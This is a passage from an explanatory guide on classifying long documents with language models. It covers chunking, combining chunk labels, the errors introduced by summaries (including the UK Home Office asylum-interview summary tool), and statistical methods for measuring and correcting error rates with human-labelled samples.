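Scores fell most on questions that required combining several documents. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, one large Qwen model's score fell from 93% to 82% on questions that a single document could answer, and from 93% to 61% on questions that needed several. The longer inputs also contained more documents to search and combine, so length alone does not explain these losses. If classification follows the same pattern, accuracy will fall more with length on criteria that depend on the whole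 document than on criteria that one passage can settle.

Roig also asked models about people and things that were not in the documents. Even at 32,000 tokens and with the best settings, the median model invented an answer about a quarter of the time. In classification, the equivalent error would be flagging a document because of a clause it does not contain. If the prompt requires the model to quote the clause, searching the document for the quotation can catch this error.

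Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report a sudden collapse in performance once the input fills 40–50% of the context window. Their result is weak support for a general limit because they tested only one small model. They also took their short and long texts from different collections and did not vary the length of any one text, so the collapse may be due to harder questions about the longest stories.

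None of these three studies tested classification, but Sebők and colleagues did. GPT-4 Turbo performed much worse than trained models on their long texts. In English, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the best trained model. In Hungarian, the scores were 0.49 and 0.81. Sebők and colleagues suggest that GPT models struggle to understand policy content in longer texts.

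But they did not run GPT-4 Turbo on short texts for comparison, and their basic prompt contained only the text and the names of the topics. Hila and Hauser gave ChatGPT a similar prompt and short summaries, and it matched only half of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo's low scores may therefore be due more to unwritten coding conventions than to length.

Researchers have done little to measure how length affects a chatbot's classifications, and none of these studies included the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Users can test this on their own documents by taking some with known labels and marking the passages that determine each label. They then have the model label the passages alone and then the full documents, using the same prompt. If it does clearly worse on the full documents, the length or the surrounding text is causing errors.

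Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, then answers the question from a new prompt containing only the question and those passages. On maths problems embedded in about 26,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of a small Mistral model from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had less room to improve, gained up to 4 points on a test of questions about documents.

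For a contract, the first prompt would tell the model to extract every passage that describes a service, and the second would tell it to apply the criterion to those passages. This keeps the contract's own wording. But if the model misses the interpreters' clause in the first step, it won't have that clause in the second.

### How to divide a document

If a document fits comfortably in the context window, there may be no reason to divide it. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared chunking with supplying the whole document for question answering, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window. Chunking neither improved accuracy nor reduced cost, and supplying the whole document worked better on questions that required facts from separate passages. The test put chunking at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately cut documents averaging about 1,300 tokens into 256-token pieces. The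 documents were also far shorter than most contracts, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from chunking at 150,000 tokens.

A document must be split into chunks when it exceeds the model's context window, which still happens with small models that an organisation runs on its own computers. Large chunks keep more of the context, but many models are more accurate on small ones. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a method for long legal documents, uses chunks of equal size and repeats some text between them to reduce the loss of context at the cuts. ItColBERT also used overlapping chunks, each 2,000 characters long with an overlap of 200.

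Cutting a document into equal pieces is easy but can separate a rule from its exception. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text where neighbouring sentences differ most in meaning, then uses a trained classifier to select the chunks that matter for the question. This method answered questions better than other strong methods. For contracts, a simpler option is to cut at clause boundaries and attach the title and the definitions to every chunk. This should prevent the mistake about "Personnel", though it cannot help with every cross-reference.

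Labeling only some of the chunks also saves money. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) does this with a trained classifier. Sampling makes sense for features that run through a whole document, such as its type. It is risky when one clause decides the label, because a random sample of 10 chunks out of 30 has a two-in-three chance of missing a clause that appears in only one.

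The prompt also needs a label for chunks that contain no evidence either way, since most of a hospital contract concerns payment, insurance or liability.

### Combining the labels

The simplest rule is to flag a document if the model flags any of its chunks. This suits criteria that one passage can settle, but a small error rate per chunk can produce a large one per document. Suppose the model wrongly flags 2% of irrelevant chunks. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets 30 such chunks right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the rule wrongly flags about 45% of 30-chunk documents that do not meet the criterion.

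Flagging a document whenever any of its chunks is flagged produces more false positives for long documents. With a 2% false positive rate per chunk, this rule would wrongly flag about 10% of documents with 5 chunks and 87% of those with 100. Long contracts would therefore appear to meet the criterion more often than short ones even if there were no real difference. Keeping the error rate for 30-chunk documents at 2% would require a false positive rate of about 0.07% per chunk.

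Requiring more than one flagged chunk reduces false positives, but it can also miss a document whose relevant clause appears in only one chunk. The table assumes 30 chunks, independent errors, and a model that correctly flags 90% of relevant chunks.

| Flag the document if the model flags | Documents wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged, one relevant chunk | Correctly flagged, five relevant chunks |
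|---|---|---|---|
| any chunk | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| at least two chunks | 12% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| at least three chunks | 2% | 10% | 99.5% |
| more than half the chunks | almost none | almost none | almost none |

The three-chunk rule works very well for a topic that comes up repeatedly but very badly for a single clause about interpreters. Under the first rule, sensitivity is 94% rather than 90% because the model sometimes misses the relevant chunk but wrongly flags another. The document then gets the right label based on the wrong passage, and a reviewer who checks that passage may reject the label.

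Errors within a document are rarely independent. A hospital's standard privacy clause might mention patients in several chunks and mislead the model each time. Suppose that all the false positives occur in the 10% of documents that contain such wording, and that the model wrongly flags 20% of the chunks in those documents. The average is still 2% per chunk, but the any-chunk rule now wrongly flags about 10% of documents, rather than the 45% expected if errors were independent.

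The stricter rules then lose most of their advantage. Requiring three flagged chunks would lower the share of documents wrongly flagged only from 10.0% to 9.6%, because a misleading document usually produces at least three errors. Correcting the prompt so that standard privacy wording doesn't count would work better. Overlapping chunks cause a similar problem, since one misleading sentence can appear in two chunks and count twice.

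The right rule also depends on how the question is phrased. If Lavingia's tool had asked whether each chunk was unrelated to direct patient care, the answer for a page about invoices would have been "yes". The any-chunk rule would then have flagged nearly every contract, even one that supplied ward nurses. The prompt should ask whether each chunk shows patient care, and the tool should flag a contract for cancellation only if no chunk does. This reverses the effects of errors, so a false positive in one chunk spares a contract unnecessarily, while a missed passage can put a needed service on the cancellation list.

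The model can also give each chunk a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. ItColBERT used the highest chunk score for the whole document, so a single strong passage is enough to give the document a high score. If the scores were averaged instead, a document with one chunk at 0.95 and 29 at 0.02 would score only 0.05. An average is more suitable for a theme that runs through the document. Neither method can establish a contract's main purpose, because the number of pages about a service doesn't reliably indicate its share of the price.

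Scores also let the user adjust the threshold. As *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* points out, a system that returns only labels gives the user no way to trade false positives against false negatives. The threshold should be set on documents about as long as those being classified, because the highest of 100 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 5 even when nothing relevant is present.

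A second check is often better than a stricter rule. The any-chunk rule selects candidates, and a model then judges each one using a new prompt that contains the flagged passages, the surrounding text and the definitions. If this check rejected 90% of the wrongly flagged documents and kept 95% of the correctly flagged ones, the false positive rate in the 30-chunk example would fall from 45% to 4.5%, and sensitivity for a single relevant clause would fall only from 94% to 90%. These rates are hypothetical, and the same model will probably repeat some of its mistakes on the same passage.

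## Classifying from a summary

People often give the model a summary instead of the full document because models tend to do worse on long inputs, which also cost more. Justin Fox's labels for the NEH grants were based on descriptions a few lines long. Whoever writes the summary chooses which facts the classifier receives, often without knowing what criterion it will apply.

### How a summary changes the label

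Suppose a hospital has a 60-page contract for cleaning, catering and security. A clause on page 41 requires the supplier to send an interpreter to a patient's appointment when none of the hospital's own interpreters are available. Under the earlier patient-care criterion, interpreting at appointments counts no matter how small its share of the price, so the right label is "yes".

A one-paragraph summary would probably mention cleaning, catering and security but leave out the interpreters. Every sentence in it would be accurate, but a model that read only the summary would answer "no". Nobody could detect this false negative from the summary, because a contract without the interpreters' clause could have the same summary.

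A summary can also drop a qualification. If the clause provided interpreters "except at clinical appointments", shortening it to "provides interpreters" could turn a correct "no" into a false positive. A passing mention also becomes more prominent when the text around it is cut, as seems to have happened with the word "inclusive" in the whaling museum's grant description.

Omissions have the opposite effect when the criterion is that something is absent. If an office is looking for contracts with no termination clause, a summary that leaves out a contract's termination clause produces a false positive.

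How likely each error is depends on who writes the summary and for what purpose. These are invented examples for the interpreters' contract.

| Kind of text | What the model might receive | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own summary | "Patient-centred services that support excellent care" | "yes", for the wrong reason |
| General summary by a model | "Cleaning, catering and security for a large hospital" | "no" |
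| Summary written for the criterion | "The supplier provides interpreters at patient appointments" | "yes", with the condition missing |
| Verbatim extract | the interpreters' clause, word for word | "yes" |

Suppliers and grant applicants write summaries to persuade, so they choose words they expect the reader to like. If they learn the criterion, they can change the wording without changing the project. But they also know the main purpose of the work, so their summaries can be useful under a "main purpose" rule. In the Swedish grant study, a model that read only titles and summaries matched the experts' scores best.

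A model's general summary also suits a "main purpose" rule, because it covers the main topics. It is a poor choice for an "any service" rule, where a minor clause can decide the label.

If the model is asked to summarise everything that concerns patient care, the summary should include the interpreters. But the model then has to apply the criterion while it selects the material, and any mistake carries over into the label. The summary will also be entirely about patient care, even if the contract barely mentions it.

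Verbatim extracts keep the conditions in each clause, but they still depend on somebody, or some model, selecting the right passages.

### Search results labelled from summaries

The most direct test of summaries comes from research on search engines. To compare search systems, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query, and models now do some of this labelling. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) examined how reading a summary instead of the document affects the model's labels.

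The study used three collections from TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems. People had rated each document's relevance to a query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), using the full text. GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each document, of about 80 and 120 tokens, without being given the query. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, then rated the documents from the full text and from each summary.

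GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well in all three conditions. When Mohtadi and colleagues counted any rating above 0 as relevant, its kappa on the three collections was 0.517, 0.481 and 0.396 from the full text, and 0.524, 0.490 and 0.397 from the 80-token summaries.

With 80-token summaries, GPT-4o rated more documents irrelevant in every collection than it did with the full text. In the newest collection, the share rose from 21.1% to 26.1%. Most of the change came from documents it had rated 1 (marginally relevant) on the full text. The human raters had called 37.3% irrelevant, so the summaries brought the model's overall proportions closer to theirs.

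If the model flags fewer documents but kappa stays the same, one kind of error must have replaced another. The published figures are enough to work out how much. Kappa and the two flag rates give the share of documents on which the model and the people disagree, which equals the share that are false positives plus the share that are false negatives (FP + FN). The model's flag rate minus the people's rate equals FP − FN. Solving these two equations gives the following approximate results for GPT-4o.

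| Collection | Sensitivity, full text | Sensitivity, 80-token summary | Specificity, full text | Specificity, 80-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 82% | 79% | 70% | 74% |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 79% | 75% | 73% | 77% |
| Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2024 | 92% | 88% | 44% | 49% |

The 2024 collection has 20,277 rated query-document pairs. GPT-4o missed about 970 of the relevant pairs when it read the full text and about 1,550 when it read the 80-token summaries, an increase of 60%, although kappa hardly changed.

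Llama's ratings were much less stable. On the 2020 collection, it rated 54% of documents irrelevant from the full text, 30% from the 80-token summaries and 63% from the 120-token ones. Its agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.26, 0.10 and 0.29 respectively. Anyone using a small model should therefore test the summary length as well as the prompt.

### Why a ranking can survive wrong labels

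TREC uses its labels mainly to rank search systems, and labeling from summaries instead of full documents barely changed how closely GPT-4o's ranking matched the human one. Mohtadi and colleagues ranked the 59 systems submitted in 2020, first with the human labels and then with GPT-4o's. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On the main measure of search quality, tau was 0.938 with labels from full documents and 0.937 with labels from 80-token summaries. In both cases, about 97% of the 1,711 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking.

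Wrong labels matter less here because each system's score combines many documents. Suppose one system finds 100 relevant documents and another finds 80 different ones, and the summaries cause the model to miss a tenth of each set. The scores become 90 and 72, so the first system still scores higher despite 18 wrong labels. But if the documents were grant applications, 18 applicants would get the wrong answer.

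The ranking of systems is reliable only if the errors affect all of them about equally. On the 2020 collection, a measure that gives more weight to the top places fell from 0.79 with full documents to 0.70 with 80-token summaries, so choosing the single best system from summaries is riskier than the tau suggests. Comparing groups of applicants carries a similar risk if one group's summaries omit evidence more often.

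Mohtadi and colleagues conclude that summaries are a cheap and faithful substitute for full texts when building such collections. That is reasonable for GPT-4o and texts of this length. But documents in the 2024 collection averaged about 363 tokens, so even an 80-token summary was more than a fifth as long as the average document. A 60-page contract might have 40,000 tokens, and a summary on the same scale would run to about 13 pages, which is longer than most people would write.

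The savings are also smaller than they look. Labelling the 2024 pairs cost about $35 from full documents and $22.50 from 80-token summaries, but the second figure excludes the cost of having a model read every document in full to summarise it. That extra cost is worthwhile when one summary serves many queries. Someone with a single criterion could have the model label each document during that first reading instead.

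### When an extract makes a case look worse

Sentences copied word for word can still mislead a model if they are a biased sample of the document. Brinner and Zarrieß found this in *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025), using 436 papers on invasive species. Conservation researchers had rated the impact reported in each paper at one of five levels of severity or as "data deficient". The levels depend on fine distinctions. For example, an impact is "minor" if it harms individual native plants or animals without reducing their populations, and "moderate" if at least one native population declines.

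The researchers who made these assessments had also marked the sentences they used as evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß trained a small model to find similar sentences and gave Llama 3.1 8B the top 15 from each paper. Llama classified 37.3% of the test papers correctly from the full text, but only 23.7% from the extracts. The published scores fit a test set of 59 papers, so Llama probably got 22 papers right from the full text and 14 from the extracts.

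With the extracts, Llama chose the less severe categories too rarely. Brinner and Zarrieß think the condensed evidence of harm led it to choose more severe categories than it had when it read the whole paper. A full paper also describes methods, other species and measurements that found no effect, and a reader who never sees these can easily overestimate the damage.

Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because PubMedBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on extracts of the same kind, improved from 44.6% to 53.8%. It probably learned from training how severe a paper's impact usually is for a given kind of extract. Llama had only the official definitions, which are written for readers who know the whole study.

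Other ways of choosing sentences worked better. Llama reached 44.1% accuracy with sentences selected for their influence on a trained classifier. It reached 40.7% when it labelled ten random samples of 15 sentences and the most common label was used. With either method, Llama classified only two to four more papers correctly than it did with the full text. This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that shortening a text does not necessarily lower accuracy.

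When a criterion involves degree, it makes sense to extract evidence on both sides. For example, a prompt about the severity of a contract breach should ask for passages that suggest the damage was limited as well as those that describe it. The final prompt should also explain that the text consists of extracts and mark the gaps between them, which improved Llama's results in this study.

Brinner and Zarrieß prompted Llama to write one sentence summarizing the key information before giving its label, and this improved the results significantly. Llama still had the supplied text in its prompt, so adding the summary did not remove any evidence.

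### When the summary describes the wrong things

A fluent, informative summary can still leave out what the label depends on. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities*, Alam and Riloff (2026) sorted 5,400 mostly obscure organisations into 27 industries, using either a summary by GPT-4o mini or the snippets from Google's top ten results. They trained GPT-4o mini as a classifier on each kind of text separately, and its F1 score was 0.664 with the summaries and 0.817 with the snippets.

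Alam and Riloff then read 25 cases in which the summary had led to the wrong label and the snippets to the right one. In four, GPT-4o mini produced no summary because it lacked information. In others, it emphasised the wrong activity. For instance, its summary of Sparton Corp stressed secondary work such as medical instruments, and the classifier put the company under measuring and medical equipment instead of electronics. They found that the summaries read well but often "omitted the most relevant operational information".

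This is only indirect evidence about summaries of documents, because GPT-4o mini wrote from the organisation's name alone and may never have had some of the missing facts. The 25 cases also don't measure how often such omissions happen, because Alam and Riloff chose cases in which the snippets had succeeded.

The prompt probably contributed to the problem. It required each organisation's vision and mission as well as its activities, so the summary of a small gold-mining company included a paragraph about "environmental stewardship". That paragraph would fit almost any mining company and many other organisations. A summary used for classification should leave out anything that does not help distinguish the categories.

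In this test, adding the summaries to the snippets raised F1 slightly, from 0.817 to 0.822. In a second task, on the specialties of health-care providers, adding GPT-4o mini's summaries lowered F1 from 0.728 to 0.705. On this evidence, adding a summary to the source text is much safer than replacing the text with it.

### What lost evidence does to the error rate

In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 documents met the criterion, and the model flagged 90% of those 500. Suppose the model now reads summaries instead, and 15% of them omit the deciding evidence. Suppose it still flags 5% of the affected documents, perhaps because of other wording.

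Of the 500 documents, 425 keep their evidence, and the model flags 90% of those, or about 382. The other 75 lose it, and the model flags about 4. That makes about 386 in total, so sensitivity falls from 90% to about 77%, and the number of missed documents rises from 50 to about 114. In general,

sensitivity = (1 − share of summaries that lose the evidence) × 0.90 + (share that lose it) × 0.05

With these rates, each extra percentage point of summaries that lose the evidence adds about four missed documents.

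Overall accuracy would barely reflect the increase in misses. If false positives stay at 950, accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.4%. If the summaries also omit enough passing mentions to reduce false positives to 800, accuracy rises to 90.9%, even though misses have more than doubled.

A test can miss the loss completely if the coders also work from the summaries. They would label the 75 affected documents "no", the model would usually do the same, and most of these errors would count as correct answers. Measured sensitivity would still be about 90%. The reference labels therefore have to come from the full documents, as they did in the study by Mohtadi and colleagues.

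An evaluator can measure the loss before running a classifier by taking documents known to meet the criterion, marking the passage that decides each one, and counting how many summaries keep its substance. General scores for summary quality cannot replace this check. Mohtadi and colleagues' prompt scored between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance on a separate benchmark, but the summaries it produced still changed GPT-4o's labels.

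### Summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

A summary can affect a decision even when a person makes the decision. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. An applicant's interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers have had a language model's summary of it. The tool does not recommend a decision.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from 2024. Caseworkers who used an AI summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Of the 26 users who answered the first survey, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

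Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation's main reassuring finding was that, in a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool. But caseworkers using the tool received only summaries that had passed the check, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary.

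After the pilots, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the Open Rights Group. The group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, called on the government to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit.

The 0.3% is an estimate that compares 203 checked summaries with about 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If the tool produced far fewer than 70,000, the share checked was higher. Either way, most summaries now reach caseworkers without the check that every summary had in the pilot.

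Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed the first check. Experts rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. The campaigners call both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. That may be true, but the Home Office has not published enough about either check to show that they used the same standard. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate of second-stage failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

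The new checks also seem badly suited to finding omissions. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's rule from a freedom-of-information response. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this does not count as a failure. A summary that omits the main reason for a claim could therefore pass if the expert still finds it useful for orientation. The 22% may understate how many summaries omit something important.

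In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, the Home Office defended the tool by saying that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to decide it. A spokesperson repeated this to WIRED in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson added that the department regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate, which is choosing its topics for next year, has asked the Open Rights Group for more information.

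If caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully, an omission from the summary should do little damage. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved came from the time spent reviewing transcripts. He may be right, but a reader who already knows the outline of a case can also read the transcript faster without skipping anything. Several caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, which fits that explanation. None of those interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, though they might not have noticed if it had. The pilot did not record how much of each transcript caseworkers read.

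Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, argued in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that keeping a human "in the loop" still leaves clear risks if that person relies on inaccurate information in the summary. The risk is greatest when a caseworker forms a view of the claim from the summary and then reads the transcript to confirm it.

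The pilot summaries did not include references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers told evaluators that this limited the time they saved. References would make a summary's statements easier to check, but would not help anyone notice omissions. The applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission, but according to Illingworth, applicants cannot see the summary, although they can correct the record of their interview.

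## Measuring the error rate on documents that people have labelled

A classifier's error rate depends on the model, the prompt, the criterion and the documents, so a hospital office cannot learn from published studies how often its model mislabels its contracts. To find out, the office needs people to label some of those contracts so it can compare their labels with the model's.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

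The office starts with a random sample of the documents it will classify, because the contracts staff have at hand may be much easier or harder than the rest.

The sample should also come from the whole collection, before a keyword search has removed anything. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) explains why for lawsuits, where each side must find and hand over the relevant documents in its files. Suppose a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human readers recognise 75% of the ones the software kept. The whole process then finds only 42% of the relevant documents (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), but testing the software alone would give 80%.

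At least two coders then label each document independently. They read the full text, including annexes, and apply the same written criterion the model receives. They should not see the model's label or its reason. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which a language model's suggestions shifted annotators' labels on subjective tasks. Using those labels as the reference can inflate the model's score. Grossman and Cormack compare coders who know the earlier label to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer.

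When the coders have finished, the office calculates how often they agreed before settling any disagreements through discussion or a third reader. It should keep the original labels, because they show what score a careful person would get. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert judging relevance in lawsuits, scored against another, would reach about 65% for both sensitivity and precision.

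The office then divides the labelled documents at random into two parts. It uses one part to revise the prompt and leaves the other untouched until the prompt is final. Without the second part, the reported score will be too high. Suppose the office tries ten prompts on the same 100 documents, and each prompt is really 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would probably score about 94% or 95% by luck.

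If the prompt allows the label "unclear", the office should decide before the final test how to count it. Leaving out the documents that the model labels "unclear" would make its score look better by removing the cases that were hard to classify.

The final report should break the results down by subgroup and document type. In the 10,000-document example, suppose 430 of the 500 documents that meet the criterion come from hospitals and 70 from small clinics. If the model finds 408 of the hospital documents (95%) and 42 of the clinic documents (60%), its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Ashwin and colleagues, cited by Haman, found a similar problem in interviews, where the models' errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed.

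### How many documents to label

A score from a sample needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of samples. For sensitivity, the width of the interval depends on how many of the sampled documents meet the criterion, and at a prevalence of 5% a random sample contains few of them. The figures in the table are for a model that scores exactly 90% on both measures in the sample.

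| Random sample | Documents meeting the criterion | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 70% to 97% | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 79% to 96% | 88% to 92% |
| 2,400 | 120 | 83% to 94% | 89% to 91% |

Vendors of legal search software often say that a random sample of 385 documents has a "margin of error of ±5%", and that a sample of 2,400 has a margin of ±2%. Those margins are correct for a share of the whole sample, such as the share of documents flagged. Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin for sensitivity is several times larger, and conclude that such samples can reveal a major failure but aren't enough to guarantee success.

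Labelling 2,400 contracts twice would take 800 hours at ten minutes per reading. A faster approach is to oversample, which means labelling a larger share of the documents that are likely to be informative, and then to reweight the results. For example, the office could label 300 of the 1,400 flagged documents and 300 of the 8,600 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,400 | 8,600 |
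| Labelled by people | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, meeting the criterion | 96 | 2 |
| Documents that each labelled one represents | 4.67 | 28.7 |
| Estimated total meeting the criterion | 448 | 57 |

After reweighting, the model's estimated sensitivity is 448 / (448 + 57), or 89%, close to the true 90%. Without reweighting, the estimate is 98%, since the model flagged 96 of the 98 labelled documents that meet the criterion. This is too high because each unflagged document in the sample represents about six times as many documents as a flagged one.

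This sample measures precision well (32%, give or take 5 points), but the estimate of sensitivity depends on only two missed documents. By chance, the coders could easily have found no misses, which would have made the estimate 100%, or four, which would have made it 80%.

To find more of the misses, the office can oversample within the unflagged pile too. Suppose a search for words such as "ward" and "interpreter" finds 600 of the 8,600 unflagged documents, including 35 of the 50 misses. Labelling 300 of these 600 and 300 of the other 8,000, instead of 600 at random, would reduce the estimate's standard error from about 26 misses to about 20. The gain is modest because each miss found among the 8,000 would still count as about 27 misses in the estimate.

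The office must include some of the 8,000 in its sample, because otherwise it would learn nothing about the misses in them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, state the general rule that every document needs a known chance of selection greater than zero. Researchers can also use the model's uncertainty to choose which documents people label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes earlier methods that do this and correct for the uneven selection by weighting each document by the inverse of its chance of selection.

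### Testing the unflagged pile

If the office plans to rely on the model's "no" answers, it needs to know how many documents the model missed. Lawyers check this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the unflagged documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged documents that meet the criterion. In the example, elusion is 50 / 8,600, or 0.6%.

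Suppose the coders read a random sample of 300 unflagged documents and find no misses. If 1% of all the unflagged documents were misses, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The office can therefore say with 95% confidence only that elusion is at most about 1%, which allows up to 86 misses. If the model flagged 450 documents correctly and missed 86, its sensitivity would be 84%.

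The pile contains 50 misses, but a sample of 300 documents would include none of them about 17% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the pile contains fewer than 20 misses, the coders would have to read about 1,200 documents without finding a miss.

The elusion rate can also be low when sensitivity is very poor, if few documents meet the criterion. Suppose only 100 documents in the collection meet it and the model misses 80 of them. If the model leaves 8,600 documents unflagged, elusion is only 0.9%, although sensitivity is 20%. A report on an elusion test should therefore also give the estimated number of misses and compare it with the number of documents correctly flagged.

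Some lawyers settled on a fixed sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this "odd fixation on the number 2399" to the sample needed to estimate elusion with a margin of 2 percentage points. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half the pile are misses. It would be too wide to be useful here, since 2% of 8,600 is 172 documents, more than three times the number of misses. But with elusion of only 0.6%, the margin is narrower, and a sample of 2,399 would put the number of misses at roughly 30 to 80.

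The test also means less if the office keeps drawing new samples until one contains no misses. If it draws up to five samples of 300, it has about a 60% chance of getting a clean one, even though the 50 misses are still there.

Lewis and colleagues prove a related result for legal searches in which people read documents until the estimated sensitivity reaches a target. An estimate that is too high by chance can end the search too early, so the true sensitivity is on average lower than the target. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the average is about 45%. The shortfall is much smaller with larger samples, but it can still matter because courts have sanctioned parties that missed their stated targets.

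The simplest protection is to fix the sample size in advance and report the first result. An office that wants to check its results as the labels come in needs a different kind of interval, called a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* explains that confidence sequences remain valid whenever the labelling stops, while ordinary intervals generally do not.

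If the test finds misses, the office should read them to see what went wrong and revise the prompt. Those documents then become part of the set used for revision, so the office needs a fresh sample to test the new prompt.

### Correcting a total for known errors

Sometimes the office needs only a total, such as how many contracts pay for patient care. The model's own count is then badly wrong, because it flags 14% of the documents when only 5% meet the criterion. If the office knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct this. The flagged share is made up of correct and incorrect flags:

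flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' answers.

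The formula corrects the count but not the individual labels, so it does not help anyone decide what to do about a particular contract. The office learns that about 500 contracts meet the criterion, but its list of 1,400 still includes 950 that do not meet it and omits 50 that do.

When prevalence is low, a small error in the measured specificity also changes the corrected count a lot. If the office measured specificity as 88% instead of 90%, the formula would give 2.6%, and at 92% it would give 7.3%. An estimate from a sample of 400 can easily be off by two percentage points.

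If the measured specificity were below 86%, the corrected share would be negative. Researchers usually set such results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of peer review. But this pushes the average estimate up, because the negative estimates are raised and the high ones are not lowered. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the formula overestimated prevalence when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. The 10,000-document example meets both conditions.

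The people who label documents to measure sensitivity and specificity could instead label a random sample and count how many meet the criterion. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90% and plenty of labels, correcting the model's estimate is more precise only if the true share is between about 17% and 83%. At 5%, the office would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

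Lee and colleagues also tested seven models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. None of the models was accurate enough for the correction to work better than using human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Newer methods combine human and model labels in one estimate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the model's count and uses human labels on a random sample of documents to estimate how far off it is. Suppose people label 500 documents and find that 25 (5%) meet the criterion, while the model flags 70 of the same documents (14%). The model's figure is 9 percentage points too high in the sample, so the office subtracts 9 points from the share the model flags in the rest of the collection.

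As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, this estimate is correct on average even if the model is biased. It can still be imprecise, because the correction varies from sample to sample.

A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human labels and uses the model for a smaller adjustment:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the rest − flagged share in the sample)

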